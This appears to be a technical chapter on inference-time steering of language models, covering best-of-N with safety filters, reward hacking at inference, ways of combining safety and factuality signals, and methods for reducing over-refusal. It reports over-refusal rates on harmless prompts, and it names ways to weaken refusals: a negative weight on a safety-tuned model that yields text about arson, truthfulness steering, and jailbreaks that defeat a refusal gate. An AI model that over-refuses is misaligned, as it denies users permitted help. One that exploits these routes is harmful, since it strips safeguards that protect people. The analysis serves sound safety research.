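A safety filter doesn't prevent this, and strong selection can favour unsafe answers that the filter missed. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of several hundred harmful prompts. They removed those that a safety classifier rejected and picked the remaining answer with the highest reward. According to a second classifier, 9.1 per cent of the results were unsafe when they picked from one answer, and 13.4 per cent when they picked from 256. With a different reward model but the same answers and filter, the figure fell to 6.8 per cent.

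The difference comes from how each reward model ranks the unsafe answers that pass the filter. Suppose that 1 per cent of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The chance of picking an unsafe answer is then 63 per cent with 100 drafts and 99 per cent with 500. An operator who combines a threshold with a strong push toward high-reward answers has to test the two together, because the filter's error rate alone is a poor guide to how often the chosen answer will be unsafe.

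These experiments select whole answers, but the theory also covers reweighting. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reweight answers by exp(λ × score), where λ sets the strength. As λ rises, the average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score among the answers produced at that λ. Raising λ therefore helps as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better, and at the best λ the covariance is zero. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this kind of condition to find the best λ from a sample of answers that have both a measured score and a more trustworthy one.

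An imperfect score doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks the answers correctly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that quality changes direction at most once as strength increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

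The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for answers whose scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 for all others. If the score is the percentile (from 0 to 1), average quality is 0.41 at λ = 0, rises to 0.58 at λ = 5, falls to 0.32 at λ = 20 and rises again to 0.99 at λ = 500. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. An operator can't assume this, so it is worth testing a wide range of strengths instead of stopping at the first decline.

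### Choosing a strength on held-out prompts

The right strength depends on the base model, the signal, the sampler settings and the users, so published values are only starting points. An operator can choose one as follows:

1. Collect prompts that the signal's training data didn't include. Use harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. For factuality, include questions that the base model already answers correctly. Set aside part of each group for a final check.
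2. Choose a measure of success that is independent of the signal. For safety, this could be human ratings or a judge model that played no part in training or guiding the system. For factuality, check the answers against a trusted reference.
3. Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable on the harmless prompts, for example one extra refusal per 100 and no measurable drop in quality.
4. Have the model write full answers at λ = 0 and at a range of higher strengths, with the sampler settings that users will get. Continue until the text clearly breaks down, for example by repeating itself or ignoring the prompt.
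5. Among the strengths that stay within the limits from step 3, choose the one with the best independent score. If two are about equal, take the lower one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends a similar two-stage search for methods that edit a model's activations.
6. For a gate or threshold, vary its cutoff in the same way and record how many harmless answers it changes. Conformal risk control can set a value threshold directly from answers labelled safe.
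7. Run the chosen setting once on the prompts set aside in step 1. If it fails, collect new prompts before the next final check, because repeated checks on the same ones would turn them into tuning data.

For tasks with a known right answer, a calculation can replace part of the search for the best strength. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) estimates the best strength at each token of the correct answers and combines these estimates into one constant. This method suits factual questions better than safety, because a harmful request has many acceptable replies.

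The number of test prompts limits how small a difference between settings an operator can detect. If 5 per cent of answers are harmful, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 prompts and 0.5 with 2,000. With 200 prompts, an operator can't reliably tell a 5 per cent rate from a 4 per cent one. In the HH-RLHF table, an operator who could accept changes to a quarter of safe answers would choose the second row, where 89.5 per cent of answers are harmless. One who could accept changes to only 5 per cent would do better to improve the value estimate than to use the filter as it stands.

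## Combining several signals into one adjustment

An operator who wants answers to be both safe and accurate needs at least two signals. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which each signal has its own strength:

new logit = zᵢ + λ₁aᵢ + λ₂bᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two signals for token i. Suppose a user asks whether mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous. The mixture gives off a toxic gas, so a factuality signal favours "Yes". A safety signal learned from refusals might favour "Sorry", because the question mentions toxic chemicals. The table uses invented numbers for the first word of the answer and sets both strengths to 1.

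| | Yes | No | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Factuality signal | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safety signal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Result with factuality alone | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Result with safety alone | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Result with both | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Result with both, safety scores tripled | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

With both signals, "Yes" and "Sorry" keep their original ratio of two to one, because the factuality signal multiplies that ratio by 7.4 and the safety signal divides it by 7.4. "No" drops to 0.08 because both signals give it a low score.

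In the last row, the safety model ranks the tokens as before, but its scores are tripled to −3, −3 and +3. The probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.31 to 0.96 even though the operator hasn't changed either strength, because tripling a signal's scores has the same effect as tripling its strength.

Scores from different models are rarely in the same unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers' scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer, not how much the choice matters. If raters nearly always agree about politeness and often disagree about honesty, the politeness model will produce wider gaps and have more influence on the sum.

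Log probabilities are easier to add, as Yang and Klein did for metre and rhyme. But adding them with equal weights still treats an unsafe answer and a false one as equally bad.

### Influence is weight times spread

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) measured how far the scales of three signals can differ. In their system, a 3-billion-parameter model drafts seven candidates for the next step of an answer. Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one tuned for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for harmlessness, then score each candidate. To compute a score, the system subtracts each token's log-probability under the untuned model from its log-probability under the tuned version, averages the differences over the step, and multiplies the result by 0.1. The system picks a whole step, as blockwise decoding does, and doesn't adjust token probabilities, but the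 problem of scale is the same for both methods.

A candidate's score on any signal equals the batch average plus the batch's standard deviation times the candidate's standardised score. The average is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The signal's weight multiplies the remaining term, so the signal's influence on the ranking is its weight times its standard deviation.

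The typical spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness would have about 52 per cent of the influence, helpfulness 39 and honesty 9.

The remedy is to standardise each signal within the batch by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the bleach example, the factuality scores become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the safety scores become −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, whether or not someone has tripled them. The probabilities are then 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31.

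Standardising within a batch also magnifies differences that don't matter. In the earlier example, the politeness classifier's scores for "teacher", "plumber" and "nurse" differed only because of its errors, and their spread was a tenth of that for "stupid", "friendly" and "tall". After standardising, "stupid" and "teacher" both score −1.40. An operator can avoid this by measuring each signal's spread once, over many prompts, and dividing by that number at every step, so that a signal has little influence where its scores barely differ.

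### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife adds up the standardised scores and then compares the candidates in pairs. Each candidate has a combined score μ and an uncertainty σ, and its rating is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where the sum runs over the other candidates and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each term is the chance that candidate i is really better than candidate j, if the errors in their scores are normally distributed.

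Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 1. Their ratings are 1.68, 1.00 and 0.32. If an error inflates the top score from 2 to 10, its rating rises only to 2.00, because a candidate's rating can't exceed its number of rivals. This limits how much a reward model's mistake can distort the choice. But when the uncertainties are equal, the ratings rank the candidates in the same order as the scores, so a candidate that an error has put first stays first.

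Karmakar and colleagues state a theorem that ratings satisfying six reasonable conditions must have this general form, with some freedom in the choice of Φ and of the denominator. However, adding up (μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)² satisfies all six conditions and doesn't have the required form, so pairwise comparison is a sensible choice but not the only one.

The system approximates the ratings with a five-round tournament like those in chess, and half of each comparison depends on the probability the drafting model assigns to each step. It then draws a step at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and scores. At the published settings, this draw is close to uniform. If the seven candidates are evenly spaced, and ratings and scores agree on their order, the best has about a 23 per cent chance of being drawn and the worst 8 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for each in a uniform draw.

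The main test used 120 prompts at each of seven settings of the weights. A 32-billion-parameter model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three, so it is low if any one of them is low. Rewarded soups averages the parameters of separately tuned models, and MOD averages their logits.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
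| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unmodified 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of seven answers | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

The unadjusted model did better on the combined measure than every rival method, which suggests that the rivals' settings were poorly suited to this test. MOD was the safest because it refused two thirds of the prompts.

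Swiss-Knife's lead is also hard to attribute, because an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter drafting model generates all of its text and the comparison doesn't include that model on its own. Swiss-Knife picks among that model's candidates almost at random, so much of the gain in quality could come from the drafting model.

When Karmakar and colleagues switched off standardising, the average combined score on half of the prompts fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246, quality fell by 0.196 and safety hardly changed, which is the order expected from their spreads. But the experiment also removed every other normalisation, including one that balances ratings against scores in the final draw. Without it, the ratings counted 524 times as much as the scores, so some of the loss may have come from that imbalance rather than from the mismatch between objectives.

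Even with standardisation, the weights gave little control. Across the seven settings, Swiss-Knife's combined score varied by 0.028, while the unmodified model's score varied by 0.030 even though that model does not use the weights. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings.

In a separate test on 125 prompts about harmful subjects, shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates made no clear difference, while setting them all to zero made the results slightly worse. The estimates therefore softened the comparisons but didn't identify which scores were unreliable. Scoring the candidates also slows generation to 2.1 tokens per second, from 24.5 for the unmodified model.

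An operator who wanted to standardise token scores instead of whole steps would have to choose which tokens to include. If they included the full vocabulary, thousands of implausible tokens with unreliable scores would determine the spread. It makes more sense to apply the plausibility mask first and measure the spread over the remaining tokens.

### Mixing separately tuned models

Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, needs no separate scores. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from several models, each tuned from the same base model p for a different reward rₖ with the same KL penalty. Ideal tuning gives

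πₖ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(λrₖ(y))

Now raise each model's probability to a power wₖ, with powers that add up to 1, and multiply the results. The factors of p(y) combine into a single p(y), and the exponents add up:

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ ∝ p(y) exp(λ[w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)])

The right side is the ideal distribution for the weighted reward, so a weighted geometric mean of the tuned models is optimal. We can compute it without knowing the rewards by averaging the models' logits with the same weights.

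Suppose the rows for factuality alone and safety alone in the bleach example come from two tuned models. Mixing them equally gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.20 and 0.27. This adjustment is weaker than the sum because each signal now has half the weight.

The mix still has the problem of scale. If developers tuned one model with half the KL penalty of the other, its reward counts twice as much at the same nominal weight. The proof is also about complete answers, while MOD applies the rule at each token and picks the best token. GenARM, which multiplies probabilities in a similar way, distorted the binary strings for the same reason. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may make the answers worse.

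They also proved that without a penalty, no such method can always find the best answer. Suppose there are four possible answers. Answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and B has the opposite scores. Of C and D, one scores 0.5 on both and the other scores 0 on both. The model tuned for helpfulness always writes A, and the model tuned for safety always writes B. With equal weights, the best answer is whichever of C and D scores 0.5. But the tuned models are the same whether that is C or D, so no way of combining them can reliably find it.

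A KL penalty prevents this because its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Each tuned model therefore keeps some probability on every answer that the base model might write, and the change in that probability reveals the reward. Shi and colleagues showed that with penalties that lack this unlimited slope, such as total variation or chi-squared, any method that uses only the tuned models can fall short of the best result by an arbitrarily large amount.

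With KL penalties, the loss from imperfect tuning also has a limit. The weighted reward, after the penalty, falls short of the best by at most 2e^C × L, where L is the largest error in any answer's log-probability and C limits how far the models have moved from the base model. This guarantee is weak for long answers because errors add up across tokens. If a model is off by 0.05 per token in the same direction for 200 tokens, L is 10 and the limit is at least 20 points of reward.

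In experiments on a task with three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than the reward from merging the models' parameters. Shi and colleagues also mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned on data about helpfulness and harm and the other tuned for general quality. With mixing weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the coding score was 45.1, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and the toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights, the coding score was only 22.0, lower than any of the three models achieved alone. The proof doesn't cover this mixture, because models of different sizes can't share a starting point.

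Weights can also be negative, which makes the method easy to misuse. With a weight of 5 on a model tuned for better answers and −4 on one tuned for safer answers, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture produced enthusiastic text about setting fire to a house. Anyone who can download a safety-tuned model can use it as an anti-expert by giving it a negative weight.

Separate logits can also come from one model with several output layers. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train such a model, which changes its original parameters, and then take a weighted sum of the layers' logits. In their results, keeping objectives separate during training helped. On data where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty conflict, training a single output layer on everything lowered the honesty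 score from 0.30 to 0.07 and the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34. With separate layers weighted equally, the scores were 0.35 and 0.61. Using either layer alone changed these scores by at most 0.01, so here too adjusting the weighting had little effect.

### Protecting the objective that is doing worst

A high total can hide a very low score on one objective. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, therefore choose the distribution q that does best under the least favourable weights:

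maximise over q: the minimum over w of λ Σ wₖVₖ(q) − KL(q‖p)

Vₖ(q) is the expected value of objective k, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The solution is still a reweighting, but a calculation at every step, rather than the operator, sets the weights. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with a weight of zero has an expected value at least that high.

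In the bleach example with λ = 1, the weights are 0.17 for factuality and 0.83 for safety. The probabilities are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.53, and both signals average 0.05.

Unlike a weighted sum, this rule depends on where each scale has its zero. If 3 is added to every safety score, safety is never the worst objective, all the weight moves to factuality, and the probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.06. The rule assumes that a score of 1 for safety is as good as a score of 1 for factuality, whereas a sum only assumes that a gain of 1 is worth the same on both. For one of their datasets, Son and colleagues first normalise each reward using its average and standard deviation over the training answers. The worst objective is then the one that scores lowest compared with a typical answer, which is of little use if typical answers are already unsafe.

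RMOD uses blockwise decoding with one value function per objective. A 2-billion-parameter model drafts 16 blocks of 16 tokens at each step. Calculating the objectives' weights added less than 4.5 per cent to the time of ordinary blockwise decoding, though both methods took about ten times as long as the unguided model.

GPT-4o rated each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the base model's two ratings. RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for equal weights. With about 1,000 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer on a dataset with five objectives, where equal weights reduced safety while improving the other four objectives, but RMOD improved safety too.

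The exact solution can concentrate the weight on the worst objective when λ is low and spread it more evenly when λ is high. In the bleach example, safety gets all the weight when λ is below 0.69, and its share approaches one half as λ grows. Son and colleagues describe the opposite pattern and saw it in their experiments, probably because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which are smaller when λ is low. An operator who wants to protect the worst objective at a low λ should let the calculation run until the weights settle.

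### A game between objectives

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which several people try to influence one agent by offering payments. Its method, CAGE, gives each objective an imaginary sponsor. A sponsor can offer any payment for a token from zero up to the weight times the token's score, and the total payments become the signal that reweights the base model. Each sponsor tries to maximise the expected score minus the expected payment, given what the others offer. The algorithm recalculates each sponsor's offers in turn until they stop changing.

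Payments can't be negative, so in the bleach example the scores have to shift to 2, 0 and 0 for factuality and 0, 0 and 2 for safety. At a strength of 1, the factuality sponsor offers 0.30 for "Yes" and the safety sponsor offers 0.61 for "Sorry". The probabilities become 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The adjustment is weaker than with a weighted sum because both sponsors limit their offers to save money. The factuality sponsor limits its offer more because "Yes" is already likely.

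According to one of the paper's theorems, the outcome maximises the user's weighted sum of scores minus two penalties for moving away from the base model. If this were right, the base probabilities in this example would not change, which contradicts the calculation above. The proof wrongly treats a term as constant when it depends on the token probabilities. CAGE does rely on common units, because each sponsor's budget is a score times a weight. For example, tripling the safety scores raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.28 to 0.70.

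Chen and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a method's results match or exceed as the weights vary. On Alpaca-7B, CAGE reached 261, compared with 114 for MOD, the next-best method. Chen and colleagues call this an improvement of more than 200 per cent, but the increase is 129 per cent. When they added humour as a third objective and used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the base model, CAGE scored only slightly higher than GenARM, at 7.26 compared with 7.17.

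The large gain should be read with caution for two reasons. The same reward models supplied the scores and judged the answers, so some of the gain may come from over-optimising for those models. The paper also describes MOD as combining models in parameter space, as rewarded soups does, but MOD actually combines their output distributions. If the experiment followed the paper's description, the figure of 114 is a result for a different method.

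### One reward model for every set of weights

GenARM trains a separate reward model for each objective and must run all of them at every token. PARM (Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains one reward model that takes the objectives' weights as an input. According to *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), PARM keeps a small set of parameters for each objective and blends them according to the weights before generating text. UniARM instead uses the same features for every objective. It turns the weights into two lists of numbers, then multiplies the features by the first and adds the second.

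During training, UniARM draws random weights for the objectives and learns from pairs of answers. Some labels mark the better answer on a single objective, and others mark the answer with the higher weighted total. The reward model can therefore learn how objectives interact, for example that a joke may help in one conversation and hurt in another. But the weighted totals combine scores from different reward models, so any mismatch in their scales enters the training data. Correcting the mismatch or adding an objective requires retraining.

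The main benefit is speed. With three objectives and a 13-billion-parameter base model, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to write 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM both took 8.7.

It is less clear which method gives the best answers. Xie et al. and Chen et al. tested three of the same methods on Alpaca-7B with the same dataset, but their hypervolume results rank the three in opposite orders.

| Method | Tests by Xie and colleagues | Tests by Chen and colleagues |
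|---|---|---|
| MOD | 88.7 | 114.1 |
| GenARM | 97.7 | 110.7 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 102.6 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | – |
| CAGE | – | 261.3 |

The two teams used somewhat different weights and test prompts. If such differences can reverse the methods' ranking, UniARM's 19 per cent lead over PARM may not hold under other test conditions.

### Strict priority and minimum levels

If an operator believes that no gain in accuracy can justify a dangerous answer, a safety filter can first remove every token that scores below a threshold, and the factuality signal can then reweight the rest. Karmakar and colleagues suggest a similar harm threshold before Swiss-Knife's final draw, because the system sometimes picked mildly harmful text when it should have refused.

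Strict priority doesn't require choosing how much factuality to trade for safety, but it ignores accuracy below the threshold and extra safety above it. In the bleach example, a threshold of −2 removes nothing, and factuality alone gives "Yes" a probability of 0.83. A threshold of 0 leaves only "Sorry", and no threshold gives a result in between. The safety signal also gives "Yes" and "No" the same score, although a false "No" could lead someone to mix the chemicals. A filter can't correct this, because any threshold that removes the false reassurance also removes the warning.

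A less rigid option is to set a minimum average safety score and calculate the strength of the safety signal from it. If the minimum is 0 and the factuality signal keeps a strength of 1, the required safety strength is 1.41, and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50. Tripling the safety scores lowers the required strength to 0.47 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Son and colleagues mention a method by Chehade and colleagues (2025) that also uses limits set by the user.

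The table applies all these rules to the bleach example and shows the probability of "Sorry" when the safety scale changes.

| Rule | Original scores | Safety scores tripled | 3 added to safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Weighted sum after standardising | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Equal mix of tuned models | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Game between sponsors | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
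| Least favourable weights | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Average safety of at least 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Only tokens with safety of at least 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Sums, mixes and the game depend on how widely the safety scores are spread, unless someone standardises them. Filters, minimum levels and least favourable weights depend on where the scale's zero lies, so an operator who wants a filter or a minimum level needs a safety score that means the same thing on every prompt. A well-calibrated probability that the text will end safely meets this requirement. A raw reward usually doesn't, because Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt and leaves each prompt's zero arbitrary.

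## When signals pull against each other

Two signals on a common scale can still favour opposite tokens, and the right fix depends on the cause. In the bleach example, the safety signal lowered the score of a true warning because it was trained on refusals, so a better safety signal would end the conflict. But if someone asks how to make the toxic gas, the accurate steps are the harmful ones, so improving either signal would not end the conflict.

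| Cause | Typical sign in the output | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The accurate answer is the harmful one | Harmful requests succeed more often as the factuality strength rises | Settle whether to refuse before applying the factuality signal |
| Two signals respond to the same feature | Answers hedge or refuse too much once both signals are on | Fit the two strengths together |
| Two methods push one difference in opposite directions | Little change, or fewer refusals of every kind | Use one method, with a gate that picks the direction |
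| Hard rules leave no token | No answer, a loop of nonsense or a fallback reply | Check the rules in advance and decide which to relax first |
| A signal serves an unrelated purpose | Scattered errors, and too many or too few refusals | Write several answers and keep the best |
| A signal penalises a dialect | Worse text for some speakers | Compare scores on matched sentences and retrain the signal |

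### When the accurate answer is the harmful one

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful weakened its refusals. They used three interventions, none of which changes the logits directly. ITI strengthens attention heads associated with true answers. TruthX shifts the model's activations in a direction that a separate network associates with truth. For the third, the researchers trained a very small set of extra weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then applied those weights in reverse.

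All three raised accuracy on TruthfulQA and also made the model comply with more harmful requests. The table gives the results for the reversed weights as percentages. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests, and a safety classifier judged the answers.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
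| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At a strength of 2, the model gained 1.2 points of accuracy and still gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3 per cent of the harmful requests. Larger gains came only at strengths where it refused far fewer of those requests. Part of this drop in refusals may be unrelated to truth, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. The table does not include a random direction of the same size, which would help to separate the two effects.

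In the paper's example of a more truthful answer, the ordinary model refuses a question about race and crime, while the version adjusted for truthfulness lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably invented them. The interventions may have increased the model's tendency to answer as well as its accuracy, and that tendency alone would weaken refusals.

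Mahmoud and colleagues trace the conflict to shared attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers changed, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Some heads supported both false answers and refusals. Suppressing the 20 heads with the greatest overlap made harmful requests succeed much more often.

Their repair protects refusals during fine-tuning by identifying internal features linked to refusal and removing the part of each training update that would alter them. After fine-tuning on commonsense questions, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.6 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind. Its average accuracy on seven tasks was slightly lower, at 75.1 per cent against 76.4. The repair requires training, so an operator who only adjusts logits can't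 use it.

Adding a factuality signal to the logits doesn't change the attention heads, so the proposed cause doesn't apply. The signal can still weaken refusals, however. A refusal is not a correct answer, so a signal trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may give it a low score. In the bleach example, the factuality signal alone cut the probability of "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.06.

An operator could prevent this by holding "Sorry" at 0.20 and using the factuality signal only to divide the other 0.80 between "Yes" and "No". The probabilities would then be 0.70 for "Yes", 0.10 for "No" and 0.20 for "Sorry". Adding the safety signal would change them to 0.31, 0.04 and 0.65, so the chance of refusal would be the same as with the safety signal alone. In practice, refusals are hard to recognise from their first token, because "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer.

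Few published results cover adding both a safety signal and a factuality signal to the same logits. Swiss-Knife scores honesty and harmlessness together but doesn't adjust logits, and most experiments that do add several signals to the logits combine helpfulness with harmlessness. An operator who adds both safety and factuality signals should therefore measure the effect of each alone as well as the two together.

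### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. The base model gives "Take" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "Ask", as in "Ask a pharmacist", a probability of 0.2. Every answer that begins with "Ask" is safe and true. Only a quarter of those that begin with "Take" give the right dose, and the rest are both false and unsafe.

A perfect safety classifier and a perfect factuality classifier each give "Ask" a score of 1 and "Take" a score of 0.25. Each therefore multiplies the odds of "Ask" by 4, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds.

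| | Log-odds of "Ask" | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.39 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One signal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both signals | 1.39 | 4 | 0.80 |

The right probability is 0.50, because the safe answers are exactly the true ones, so the second classifier adds no information. Adding the two signals together makes the model refer far too many users to the pharmacist, even though neither classifier makes a mistake.

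Signals usually overlap only in part. The exact factor for a token is the chance that the answer will be safe, multiplied by the chance that a safe answer will also be true. If a third of the safe "Take" answers contained some harmless error, the second chance would be 1.5 times as high for "Ask" as for "Take". The odds of "Ask" would then be 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.5, and its correct probability would be 0.60.

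Tuning each strength separately can't correct this, because each signal works well at full strength when used alone. An operator can fit both strengths together on answers that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For two identical signals, any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 gives the right result here. The operator can also train the factuality classifier only on safe answers, so that it estimates the second factor directly.

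The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which reports tests of several ways to reduce toxicity. Of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75, human raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied. Stronger methods and combinations of methods widened this gap. We would expect that if methods with similar blind spots counted the same features repeatedly. But a single strong method can also widen the gap, because most of the high-scoring texts that remain can be the classifier's mistakes, so the result doesn't establish double counting as the cause.

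### One difference pushed in two directions

Self-CD, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, reduces refusals of harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" by running a chat model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety. The difference between the two sets of logits shows which tokens the safety prompt favours, and many of them begin refusals. Self-CD subtracts a multiple of that difference:

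new logit = z_safe − α(z_safe − z_plain)

If the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are 4 to 1 with the safety prompt and 1 to 1 without it, the odds after the adjustment are 4 raised to the power 1 − α.

| α | Probability of "Sorry" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.94 | Amplifies the safety prompt |
| 0 | 0.80 | Leaves the safety prompt as it is |
| 1 | 0.50 | Gives the model without the prompt |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | Pushes past the model without the prompt |

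Classifier-free guidance with a safety prompt corresponds to a negative α, and ROSE amplifies a similar difference between prompts. If an operator combines two methods that use the same pair of prompts in opposite directions, their effects partly or wholly cancel, and the extra computation produces a smaller net change.

Shi and colleagues recommend α = 2.5. Averaged over eight models, refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 37.2 per cent with the safety prompt to 4.8 per cent with Self-CD. On OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions with alarming words, the rate fell from 29.6 to 6.7 per cent. Removing the safety prompt alone lowered the rates to 20.5 and 14.7 per cent, which accounts for just over half of the first reduction and about two thirds of the second. Refusals rose again at α = 3 in all four models tested at that strength.

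They also judged that Self-CD had almost no effect on safety, but later test results contradict this. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, compared Self-CD with their own method, AdaCD, which is unrelated to the document method AdaCAD. The table gives average refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Questions | Unadjusted | Self-CD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless | 32.6 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
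| | Harmful | 99.3 | 91.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmless | 41.2 | 36.5 | 33.0 |
| | Harmful | 99.7 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| | Harmful | 99.4 | 93.4 | 99.7 |

Self-CD weakened refusals of harmful requests because it subtracts the difference whatever the user asks. AdaCD decides at each of the first few tokens whether to strengthen the refusal signal or subtract it. It compares the ordinary model with the same model under the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" AdaCD strengthens the signal if both have the same most likely token and the ordinary model gives that token at least 90 per cent of the probability that the prompted model does. Otherwise it subtracts the signal.

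For example, when a user asked how to kill someone in a video game, Qwen3 gave "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.61. If the prompted model gave "I" a probability of 0.95, the ordinary model's 0.61 would be below the required 0.86, and AdaCD would make a refusal less likely.

The gate depends on the ordinary model's predictions, which is a weakness against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes "Sure" the ordinary model's most probable token, the two models' predictions differ and AdaCD suppresses the refusal further. The tests hardly measure this risk, since the unadjusted models already refused about 99 per cent of the harmful requests.

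### Hard rules that leave no token

In one example, the base model gave "stupid" a probability of 0.95 and "friendly" 0.04, so a plausibility mask with β = 0.1 left only "stupid". If a safety filter then bans that word, there are no tokens left to sample, even though each rule is reasonable on its own.

Rules can also contradict each other regardless of the base model's probabilities. In *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, Patel and Damiano (2026) tested this on a hidden Markov model rather than a language model. Their rules required two activities to occur and each to come before the other. The decoder returned no sequence in any of 150 attempts. A language model sampler that enforced such rules exactly would also fail, because no valid output exists.

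An empty result is easy to notice, but a wrong rule doesn't always produce one. In another test, Patel and Damiano swapped two activities in the required order. The decoder still returned a sequence every time, and every sequence obeyed the rules as written, but none obeyed the correct rules. Accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 92.8 per cent, so a quick check might have missed the problem. Leaving out the ordering rules did much less harm, as 99.3 per cent of sequences were still fully valid. An operator who isn't sure a hard rule is correct may do better to leave it out.

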